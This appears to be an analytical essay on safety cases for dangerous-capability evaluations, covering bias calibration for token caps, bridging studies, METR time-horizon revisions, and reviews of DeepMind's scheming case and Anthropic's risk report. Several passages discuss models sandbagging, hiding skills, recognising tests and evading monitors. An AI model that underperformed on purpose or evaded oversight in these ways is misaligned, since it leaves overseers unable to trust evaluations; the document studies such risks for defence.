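| Calibration: the token cap lowers the reading by a factor of 7, uncertain by a factor of 1.5 | Models A, B and C, measured at both budgets | The large-budget readings are too low as well | Statistician who fitted the calibration |
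| Validated range: the calibration applies to this model and up to the 40-hour limit | A prediction of model C from models A and B, which was 12% off | The model holds back in tests, or the bias changes on tasks longer than 12 hours | Somebody outside the evaluation team |
| Margin: the 95% upper bound is below 40 hours | The calculation of the bound | The errors in the reading and the calibration are correlated | Executive who approves the release |

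All four claims have to hold. The owner of a claim must answer its defeater and notice when new evidence reopens it. Someone outside the evaluation team owns the claim about the validated range, because the people who built the calibration have the least reason to look for cases where it fails.

Writing the case this way shows that it is weaker than the 39-hour bound suggests, because that bound assumes independent errors. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the bound to nearly 41 hours, and few developers could show that the correlation is lower. Running the new model at the large budget would be better, because its result there needs no correction.

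The validated range has two open defeaters. The developer still has to test the model on exercises close to 40 hours long and address deliberate underperformance, for example by further training. Until it has done both, a reviewer should reject the inability claim, and the developer should instead assume the worst case and rely on safeguards.

#### The same bias as a caveat

A developer could instead write: "The model's horizon is 2 hours, far below the limit of 40. The token budget may have reduced performance." Both sentences are true, but the second does not affect the argument. The reader sees a 20-fold margin and a warning that would be equally true if the bias were a factor of 1.2 or 30.

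In CAE terms, the caveat is an unanswered defeater, a reason to doubt the side-claim that the evaluation is good enough to show inability. The developer proceeds as if that side-claim were true.

New evidence makes the difference obvious. If a later study put the effect of the token cap at a factor of 8 instead of 7, the upper bound in the structured version would rise to 44 hours and the claim would fail, but no sentence in the version with the caveat would need to change. A caveat is still better than not mentioning the bias, because an alert reviewer can ask how large the effect is, but the developer should have answered that question before the review.

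### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rests a capability claim on tests. It argues that severe harm by scheming would require both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, and that the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own defeaters.

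The six reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that they would not simply adopt one another's views. Two of them then searched every step of the argument for defeaters, taking one branch each and criticising each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. To counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe.

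#### The threshold

The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, one harmful change got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it.

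These were accidents, so they don't directly show how a scheming model would behave, but they undermine DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. If a model needs less stealth to cause such harm than DeepMind assumed, the threshold is too high, and even an unbiased test would compare the model with the wrong standard.

#### From failed tasks to missing abilities

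The reviewers judged the evaluation evidence by asking whether the results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They considered how well the tasks represented the ability, how firmly the results showed poor performance, and how far that performance would carry over to deployment. They found the support for carryover to deployment weak.

The reviewers gave no probabilities because they would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Invented numbers can still show how a bias weakens this kind of evidence. Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely if the ability is missing, so a reviewer who started at even odds would become 95% confident that the model lacks it. If a token cap or sandbagging makes the capable model fail 60% of the time, the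 ratio drops to about 1.6 and the reviewer's confidence to 61%.

Several tests that share a bias provide less evidence than they seem to. Five independent failures with a ratio of 1.6 each would combine to a ratio of about 10. If one shared fault caused all five, they would be little more evidence than a single failure. The reviewers similarly found DeepMind's stealth evaluations less independent than one would expect from their number.

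The reviewers saw the underlying problem as the gap between observing behaviour on specific tasks and claiming that a dangerous internal capability is absent. DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. Drawing on experience in other industries, they also argued that behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the system's inner workings.

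Probably no developer can currently meet a demand for proof that a model isn't sandbagging, and the reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. Their objection to how DeepMind handled its own defeaters is harder to dismiss. DeepMind called these defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable, which is also the problem with the caveat about the token budget.

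DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review contains no reply from the company. In its defence, DeepMind may have intended the case as exploratory research. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they judged it by the standards of a deployment decision.

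### Declared assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. For example, developers would have to justify assuming that they have considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are valid substitutes for the real danger, and that the evaluators elicited the model's full capability. They also propose that AI development should halt if an evaluation shows unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions.

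In the 40-hour example, the developer would have to declare two assumptions: that a factor of 7 accounts for the token cap, and that the model isn't hiding skills. It could support the first with measurements but would struggle to support the second. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict regulator would have grounds to stop a lot of development now. A lenient regulator might accept a short, plausible-sounding justification. The proposal's effect would therefore depend mostly on who decides what counts as adequate and what evidence they can see.

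A milder version would keep the duty to declare but change the penalty. A developer that couldn't justify an assumption could no longer rely on the inability argument and would have to show that its safeguards are strong enough for a more capable model. This version fits better with how developers have handled precautionary ratings, but it offers no protection when adequate safeguards don't exist.

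Some of this already happens voluntarily. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI during its evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a broader checklist for evaluation reports. It covers who ran the evaluation, what access they had and how others reviewed the work, with assumptions, limitations and justifications to be stated throughout.

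#### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a useful test of the proposal because its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims and states four limitations. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two of the limitations are that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

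*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and did not have that access. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text.

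Reviewers who have only the document can check whether the claims support the conclusion and whether each limitation has an answer. They can also ask how much stronger the models' covert capabilities would have to be before Claim 1 failed. They would need transcripts to find out how often the models recognised tests, and the underlying runs to find out whether a calibration works. The October reviewers could therefore check whether Anthropic had declared its assumptions, but they could check the justification for those assumptions only as far as Anthropic had written it down.

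The same limit applies to the 40-hour case. A reviewer with only the text could recalculate the 39-hour bound, question the assumption that errors are independent, and notice that no task is longer than 12 hours. The reviewer could not tell whether the sampled failures were genuine or whether the developer had predicted model C's result before measuring it.

Anthropic's report also shows why written assurances need checking. The Next Web reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over about eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself. An outside reviewer who had read only that the company used such classifiers could not have discovered it.

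METR had much more information in November, when it reviewed another section of the same report, on the risk that AI could automate AI research. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so they don't prove that more access changes a reviewer's conclusions. But the November finding concerns how capable the models were, which is difficult to judge from a developer's own summary.

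Giving one reviewer more access doesn't let others check the result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research. That is a real reason for secrecy, but a reviewer in this position should at least disclose which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, as METR had the right to do.

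Reviews are also more useful when the developer can respond before making its decision. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated assessment, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. DeepMind's reviewers had no such exchange, and they say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing information and saved much of their time.

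### Questions for a reviewer

The following questions apply to an inability claim that depends on a biased evaluation. An answer in the right-hand column should stop approval until the developer fixes the problem or replaces the claim with one about safeguards.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Which system does the claim cover, with which tools and token budget, and for how long? | "The model", with no further detail, or a test budget below what users will have and no correction for the difference |
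| In which direction is the test biased? | The developer doesn't know and has not assumed the worst |
| How large is the bias, and on which models and tasks did the developer measure it? | There is only a caveat, or the figure comes from a different kind of task |
| Has the calibration predicted a result that the developer had not yet seen? | No, or the developer chose the formula after seeing the result |
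| Are the new model and the danger threshold both inside the validated range? | Either one is outside it, and the developer has applied the usual correction anyway |
| How does the developer know that the failures were genuine and that the model wasn't holding back? | Nobody read a random sample, or the only evidence against sandbagging is that the transcripts looked clean |
| Which assumption would reverse the decision if it were slightly wrong? | The developer can't name one, or can name one but has no evidence for it |
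| Who has accepted each remaining defeater, and has an independent reviewer seen the evidence? | A defeater has no owner, or the decision depends on records that only the developer has seen |

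## Revising the assumed bias when accurate measurement returns

A year after approving a model, a developer may get a better test. Runs of 50 million tokens may have become cheap enough to do for every model, or someone may have built enough 40-hour tasks to test the limit directly. New models then need no correction for the token cap, but the developer still needs to know how large the old bias was.

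People may still be using models that the developer approved with the factor of 7. If that factor was too small, some of those approvals were mistakes. Other models will never be measured more accurately, because their makers have withdrawn them or nobody will pay for new runs. METR keeps the results of its old and new task suites separate and warns that it may skip some releases. The developer may also keep the tight-budget test to screen models for the expensive one, and the pass mark for that screen depends on the factor.

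The developer can also use the better test to check whether its past margins were wide enough. A sound 95% upper bound should turn out too low for about one model in 20. If two of four re-measured models exceed their old bounds, the margins were probably too thin, since sound and independent bounds would give that result only 1.4% of the time. If none of the four does, the developer has learned little, because by the formula for an unbroken run of failures, its bounds could still be too low for up to 53% of models.

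### Bridging studies

A bridging study measures the same models with an old and a new instrument in order to relate their readings. For each model, the developer subtracts the logarithm of the old reading from the logarithm of the new one, as in a calibration. Suppose k models give differences with an average of m and a standard deviation of s. For another model of the same kind, the developer can then predict

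ln(new) = ln(old) + m, with a standard uncertainty of s · √(1 + 1/k)

The 1/k term is the uncertainty of the average and shrinks as the study adds models, but the 1 represents differences between models, which remain however many are studied. With s equal to 0.3, four models give an uncertainty of 0.34 and sixteen give 0.31. After the first few models, widening the range of models is therefore more useful than adding similar ones.

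The developer should choose the models without regard to how surprising their old readings were. A model whose old reading looked suspiciously low probably had some bad luck on its tasks, so its new reading will tend to be higher even if the two instruments agree on average. A study of such models would overstate the bias.

The study also has to happen while the old models can still be run. When METR introduced a new suite in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the agent software. METR left out others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. That is reasonable for studying the trend, but a company that still relies on a safety case for one of those weaker models has no conversion for that model.

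When METR introduced the new tasks, it also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's open-source framework, Inspect. For three models it published horizons, in minutes, for all four combinations of task set and software, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
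| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% on Vivaria but by 53% on Inspect. The move to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and hardly changed it on the new ones. Someone who compared only the old tasks on Vivaria with the new tasks on Inspect would see a 27% rise and might attribute all of it to the tasks. Some of these differences are noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old tasks under Vivaria. It suspects that Vivaria's agent software brought out slightly more of their ability.

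### The update for an older model

Suppose an older model scored 2 hours under the tight token budget and nobody can rerun it. The developer had multiplied its score by 7, with a standard uncertainty of 0.405 in natural logarithms. The resulting upper bound was 45 hours, above the 40-hour limit. A bridging study now measures four other models at both budgets. Their large-budget scores are on average 4 times their tight-budget scores, and the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3.

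The developer could simply replace 7 with 4, but that would throw away whatever evidence supported the 7. A better method is to average the two logarithms, each weighted by the inverse of its squared uncertainty. The average of the four models has an uncertainty of 0.3/√4, or 0.15, so

m = (1.946/0.405² + 1.386/0.15²) / (1/0.405² + 1/0.15²) = 1.454

This is a factor of about 4.3. The bridging study gets 88% of the weight because it is much more precise.

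| Step | Natural logarithm | Hours or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.693 | 2 hours |
| Revised correction | + 1.454 | × 4.3 |
| Corrected value | 2.147 | 8.6 hours |
| Uncertainty of the reading | 0.588 | factor of 1.8 |
| Uncertainty of the average correction | 0.141 | factor of 1.15 |
| Differences between models | 0.300 | factor of 1.35 |
| Combined uncertainty | 0.675 | factor of 2.0 |
| Allowance at 95% | 1.64 × 0.675 = 1.107 | × 3.0 |
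| Upper bound | 3.254 | 26 hours |

The upper bound falls from 45 to 26 hours, and the claim passes. Almost all of the fall comes from the smaller factor, because the reading is as uncertain as before. Leaving out the differences between models would lower the bound to 23 hours, but would assume that the older model is exactly average.

Before combining the two estimates, the developer should check that they are compatible. Here they differ by 0.56, which is 1.3 times the uncertainty of the difference, so the gap is unremarkable. If the four models had averaged a factor of 2, the gap would have been 2.9 times that uncertainty, and the developer should have looked for the cause, because the average of two contradictory results may not describe any real model.

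Four models also give only a rough idea of how much models differ. Under the 95/95 criterion from nuclear engineering, the factor could be as high as 19. Adding the error of the reading would put the older model's bound at about 49 hours, and the claim would still fail. Whether the bridging study supports the claim therefore depends on how strict a standard the developer chose beforehand.

#### Which models the result covers

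The new factor applies only to models like the four in the study. In the three-model calibration, the ratio was 4 for a model measured at half an hour under the tight budget, 5 for one measured at 1 hour, and 7 for one measured at 2 hours. Suppose the four models in the study all measured between half an hour and 1 hour under that budget. An average ratio of 4 would be close to what the old calibration predicted for them, and would not be evidence against a factor of 7 at 2 hours. If the developer lowered the factor because of this result, it would be mistaking agreement with the old calibration for a reason to change it, and would clear the older model without justification.

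The bridged models should therefore have tight-budget readings around 2 hours, on the same kind of task and with the same agent software, and should use tokens in a similar way. Models from before November 2025 gained little from large budgets, so including two of them among the four would lower the average without showing anything about later models.

For the small-budget screen, the revised factor raises the highest acceptable reading from 1 hour 46 minutes to about 3 hours 5 minutes. The developer can use the new limit only if the study included models with readings that high. Otherwise, it should send every model above 2 hours to the large-budget test.

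### METR's revised time horizons

The January suite had 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It published these old and new horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
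| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The old readings were too low by an average factor of 1.23 for the five models from 2025, and too high by a factor of 1.9 for the two versions of GPT-4. These errors nearly cancel in the geometric mean of all seven ratios, which is 0.96 and suggests almost no correction. A developer who applied that average to a model of GPT-5's generation would have corrected in the wrong direction.

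Bias accounts for only part of this change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. It considers the new suite better overall, mainly because the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest, so the new suite could have its own bias at the lengths where the old one was weakest.

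The revision also affects margins for progress. It lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises expected growth over six months from a factor of 3.2 to just over 4.

#### An old projection on the new scale

METR's table has no January reading for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had earlier projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, below the 20 hours it used as a rough upper bound. If that projection were too low by the same factor as GPT-5's reading, the corrected figure would be 20 hours 48 minutes, slightly above the bound. Correcting by Opus 4.5's smaller factor would give just under 15 hours.

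METR's conclusion of low risk might well still hold, because METR thought even a 20-hour horizon was too short to be dangerous. But the safety case may no longer have the margin it described, which is a good reason to reopen it.

Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported a correction in the opposite direction, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, below its original 289, and would bring the projection based on GPT-5 back down to under 17 hours. A developer who had treated the January figures as final would have had to revise the same safety case twice in one quarter.

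#### Longer tasks in November

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, which added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR had previously given no precise figures above 16 hours.

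A bridging study can't convert the old readings of "at least 16 hours" to the new scale, because no conversion factor can recover the differences between models that scored near the ceiling. The developer has to run those models again on the longer tasks. If it can't, it has to keep the worst-case assumption.

Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, which would put six-month growth back at a factor of 3.2. That doubling time may cover a different period from the 89 days, so it doesn't show that the January estimate was wrong. Shrinking a margin for progress because of it would be rash.

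The new suite also can't correct old readings on work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check. METR does describe Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

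On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working exploits for them. It can also devise and carry out sophisticated attacks when given only a broad goal.

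OpenAI treated this as a preliminary assessment and kept testing. Meanwhile, it acted as if the worst case were true, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused any work with the model that did not meet the stricter controls.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days later. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel, and built working exploits. *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, explains that this was strong evidence because a skilled researcher can take weeks to find one such flaw in a well-maintained browser, and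 about as long again to turn it into an attack that runs commands on the computer. Astra did this work without step-by-step instructions.

This evidence needed no correction for bias. Astra succeeded at almost exactly what the definition describes, and a token cap or weak agent software could have hidden that ability but not created it. Failure in the same tests would have been much weaker evidence that Astra lacked the ability, because OpenAI would still have had to show that the experts had drawn out its best performance. Confirming a worst-case assumption is therefore much easier than withdrawing one.

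The result doesn't show how far OpenAI's earlier tests had understated other models' capabilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors no higher than High. It could give GPT-5.6 Sol the same expert-led tests, which would be a bridging study with a yes-or-no result. If GPT-5.6 Sol also produced working exploits for unknown flaws, OpenAI would have to reconsider the model's rating.

Under OpenAI's rules, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent almost four more weeks without the stricter controls. InfoQ adds that, according to Astra's system card, the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. Any detection rate OpenAI measured for monitors on earlier models may therefore be too high for Astra, and the safety argument now depends more heavily on monitoring.

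### Anthropic's research speed-up

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its own AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.

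In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

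METR had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use had too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

#### Counting unreleased models

The published estimates then rose quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In November, METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, by comparing how fast Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks since October 2025 with how fast they improved before.

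METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae explains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Leaving out the newest models, much like a token cap, hides the most recent progress, so it hides more when progress accelerates.

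The new estimate still doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The central estimate is just below 2, but the interval contains 2, and a rough calculation from its width gives a chance of about 40% that the true figure is above 2. Neither Anthropic nor a critic could therefore meet the burden of proof if it fell on them. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has crossed the threshold. METR's formal review was more guarded about the models Anthropic had in mid-July.

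#### How much of it is due to AI

The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI, which METR puts at about 80%. If the total speed-up is 1.9, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7, which is below the threshold. At the top of the interval, the same share gives about 2.4, so Anthropic could not use the lower figure to rule out having crossed the threshold.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it concedes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from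 weighing these explanations properly. METR reports that even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the redacted evidence are unsure how to interpret it.

Some larger figures measure researchers' productivity. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at around 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence. Researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so neither figure can replace an estimate of how fast the models improve.

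According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on 5 November by promising the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its scaling policy. To resolve the disagreement, that analysis would have to give an interval for the speed-up, include unreleased models and justify the share it attributes to AI.

### When to raise the assumed bias and when to lower it

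A developer can protect itself from both hidden danger and endless revision by agreeing on rules before the new evidence arrives:

- Raise the assumed bias as soon as one credible result shows that readings are lower than assumed, and check the result afterwards.
- Lower it only when a second study, with different models and preferably a different team, finds the same thing in the same regime.
- Reopen a decision if a new measurement exceeds the upper bound behind it, or if the revised bias moves that bound above the limit.
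- Correct a proven mistake in the calculation at once, whichever way it points.

The last rule covers cases like METR's fix in March. If somebody finds an error in the curve-fitting code, they have no reason to wait for a second study before correcting it.

For the older model, the developer would publish 4.3 as its best estimate of the factor but keep using 7 for approvals until a second study gave a similar result. If four more models also averaged 4 with the same spread, the upper bound would fall only from 26 hours to 25. The second study is meant to reveal whether the first had a fault, such as a bug in the large-budget runs.

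Suppose the developer has approved the older model, and a fifth bridged model then shows a factor of 12. The standard deviation between models rises from 0.3 to 0.56, the average factor rises to 5.5, and the upper bound rises from 26 to 43 hours. This one unusual model is enough to reverse the decision, so the developer should suspend the approval or add safeguards while it checks whether the result is genuine.

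#### The case for treating good and bad news differently

Mistakenly lowering the factor is worse than mistakenly raising it, because the developer may release a dangerous model and can't undo a theft or an attack. If the developer mistakenly raises the factor, some users lose access or face unnecessary safeguards for a few weeks. The restrictions on Astra risked only this lesser harm, and they turned out to be justified.

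Developers also benefit from a smaller factor, and they choose which studies to run and when to stop. A company that tries several sets of models could report the one with the lowest average without falsifying anything. Requiring a second study by another team makes this harder. Recent experience also suggests that findings of a larger factor are more likely to hold up than findings of a smaller one, because token caps hide more of each new generation's ability.

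#### The case against

A rule that raises the assumed bias more readily than it lowers it turns random error into a systematic overestimate. Suppose ten studies each measure a bias whose true value is a factor of 4, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural logarithms. The highest of the ten results will typically be about 5.4. A developer that raised its assumed factor after every higher result and never lowered it would end up using that figure, although the studies were right on average. If it then added a 95% margin, it would be allowing for the same error twice.

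Even without a special rule, the ordinary calculation limits how much a single favorable result can lower the upper bound. If the fifth bridged model had shown a factor of 2 instead of 12, the average would have fallen, but the factors would also have varied more between models, so the upper bound would have stayed at 26 hours.

The rule can also discourage developers from measuring the bias again. If bad results count immediately but good results count only after a second study, a developer has less reason to pay for the first study. It might keep an old, generous correction factor rather than risk a bad result. An assessor can counter this by letting every correction factor lapse unless the developer renews the evidence for it.

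On balance, the asymmetry seems justified for decisions but not for estimates. The developer should revise its best estimate of the bias as readily downward as upward, and publish that estimate even while it waits for a second study before acting on evidence that the bias is smaller. It should also state in advance how many models the second study needs and who will run it, so that it can't put off lowering the factor indefinitely.

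### Expiry conditions

A developer that decides only after bad news arrives whether the news is bad enough will be tempted to explain it away. It can avoid this by writing into the safety case, at approval, the conditions under which the approval lapses. For the older model with its revised upper bound of 26 hours, they might look like this:

| The approval lapses if | Reason |
|---|---|
| The revised estimate of the average factor rises above 6.6 | The upper bound would pass 40 hours even with no increase in uncertainty |
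| New agent software lengthens the horizons of similar models by more than a factor of 1.5 | This would use up the gap between 26 and 40 hours |
| A similar model turns out to have hidden skills in tests | Hidden skills can lower both readings equally, so the bridging study would miss them |
| The developer retrains the model or gives it new tools | The old reading describes a different system |
| A planned second bridging study is more than three months late | The lower factor still rests on one study |

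The first two conditions come from the calculation. The three months in the last row are a matter of judgement, but any fixed date is better than none. Each condition also needs an owner who receives the relevant results, because a threshold of 6.6 is useless if the team that runs bridging studies doesn't know about it.

The conditions should refer to the upper bound as well as the best estimate. Suppose Anthropic had promised to reassess its position as soon as the upper end of any internal estimate, including those for unreleased models, exceeded a speed-up of 2. The private August report, with a central estimate just under 2, would almost certainly have triggered that reassessment, but it would not have met a condition based on the central estimate.

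When a condition is met, the approval should end unless somebody renews it. If meeting the condition only starts a review, the model stays in use during the review, even though a safety case is supposed to start by assuming the system is unsafe. An abrupt end can harm people who depend on the model, so the developer could allow a short grace period with stronger safeguards. Those safeguards need to be ready in advance, or the model will stay in use without them.

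Once a developer has published a model's weights, a better measurement can reveal that the assumed bias was too small, but withdrawing approval won't remove the copies people already have. The margin at release therefore has to cover every later improvement in agent software and increase in token budgets for as long as people can run the model.
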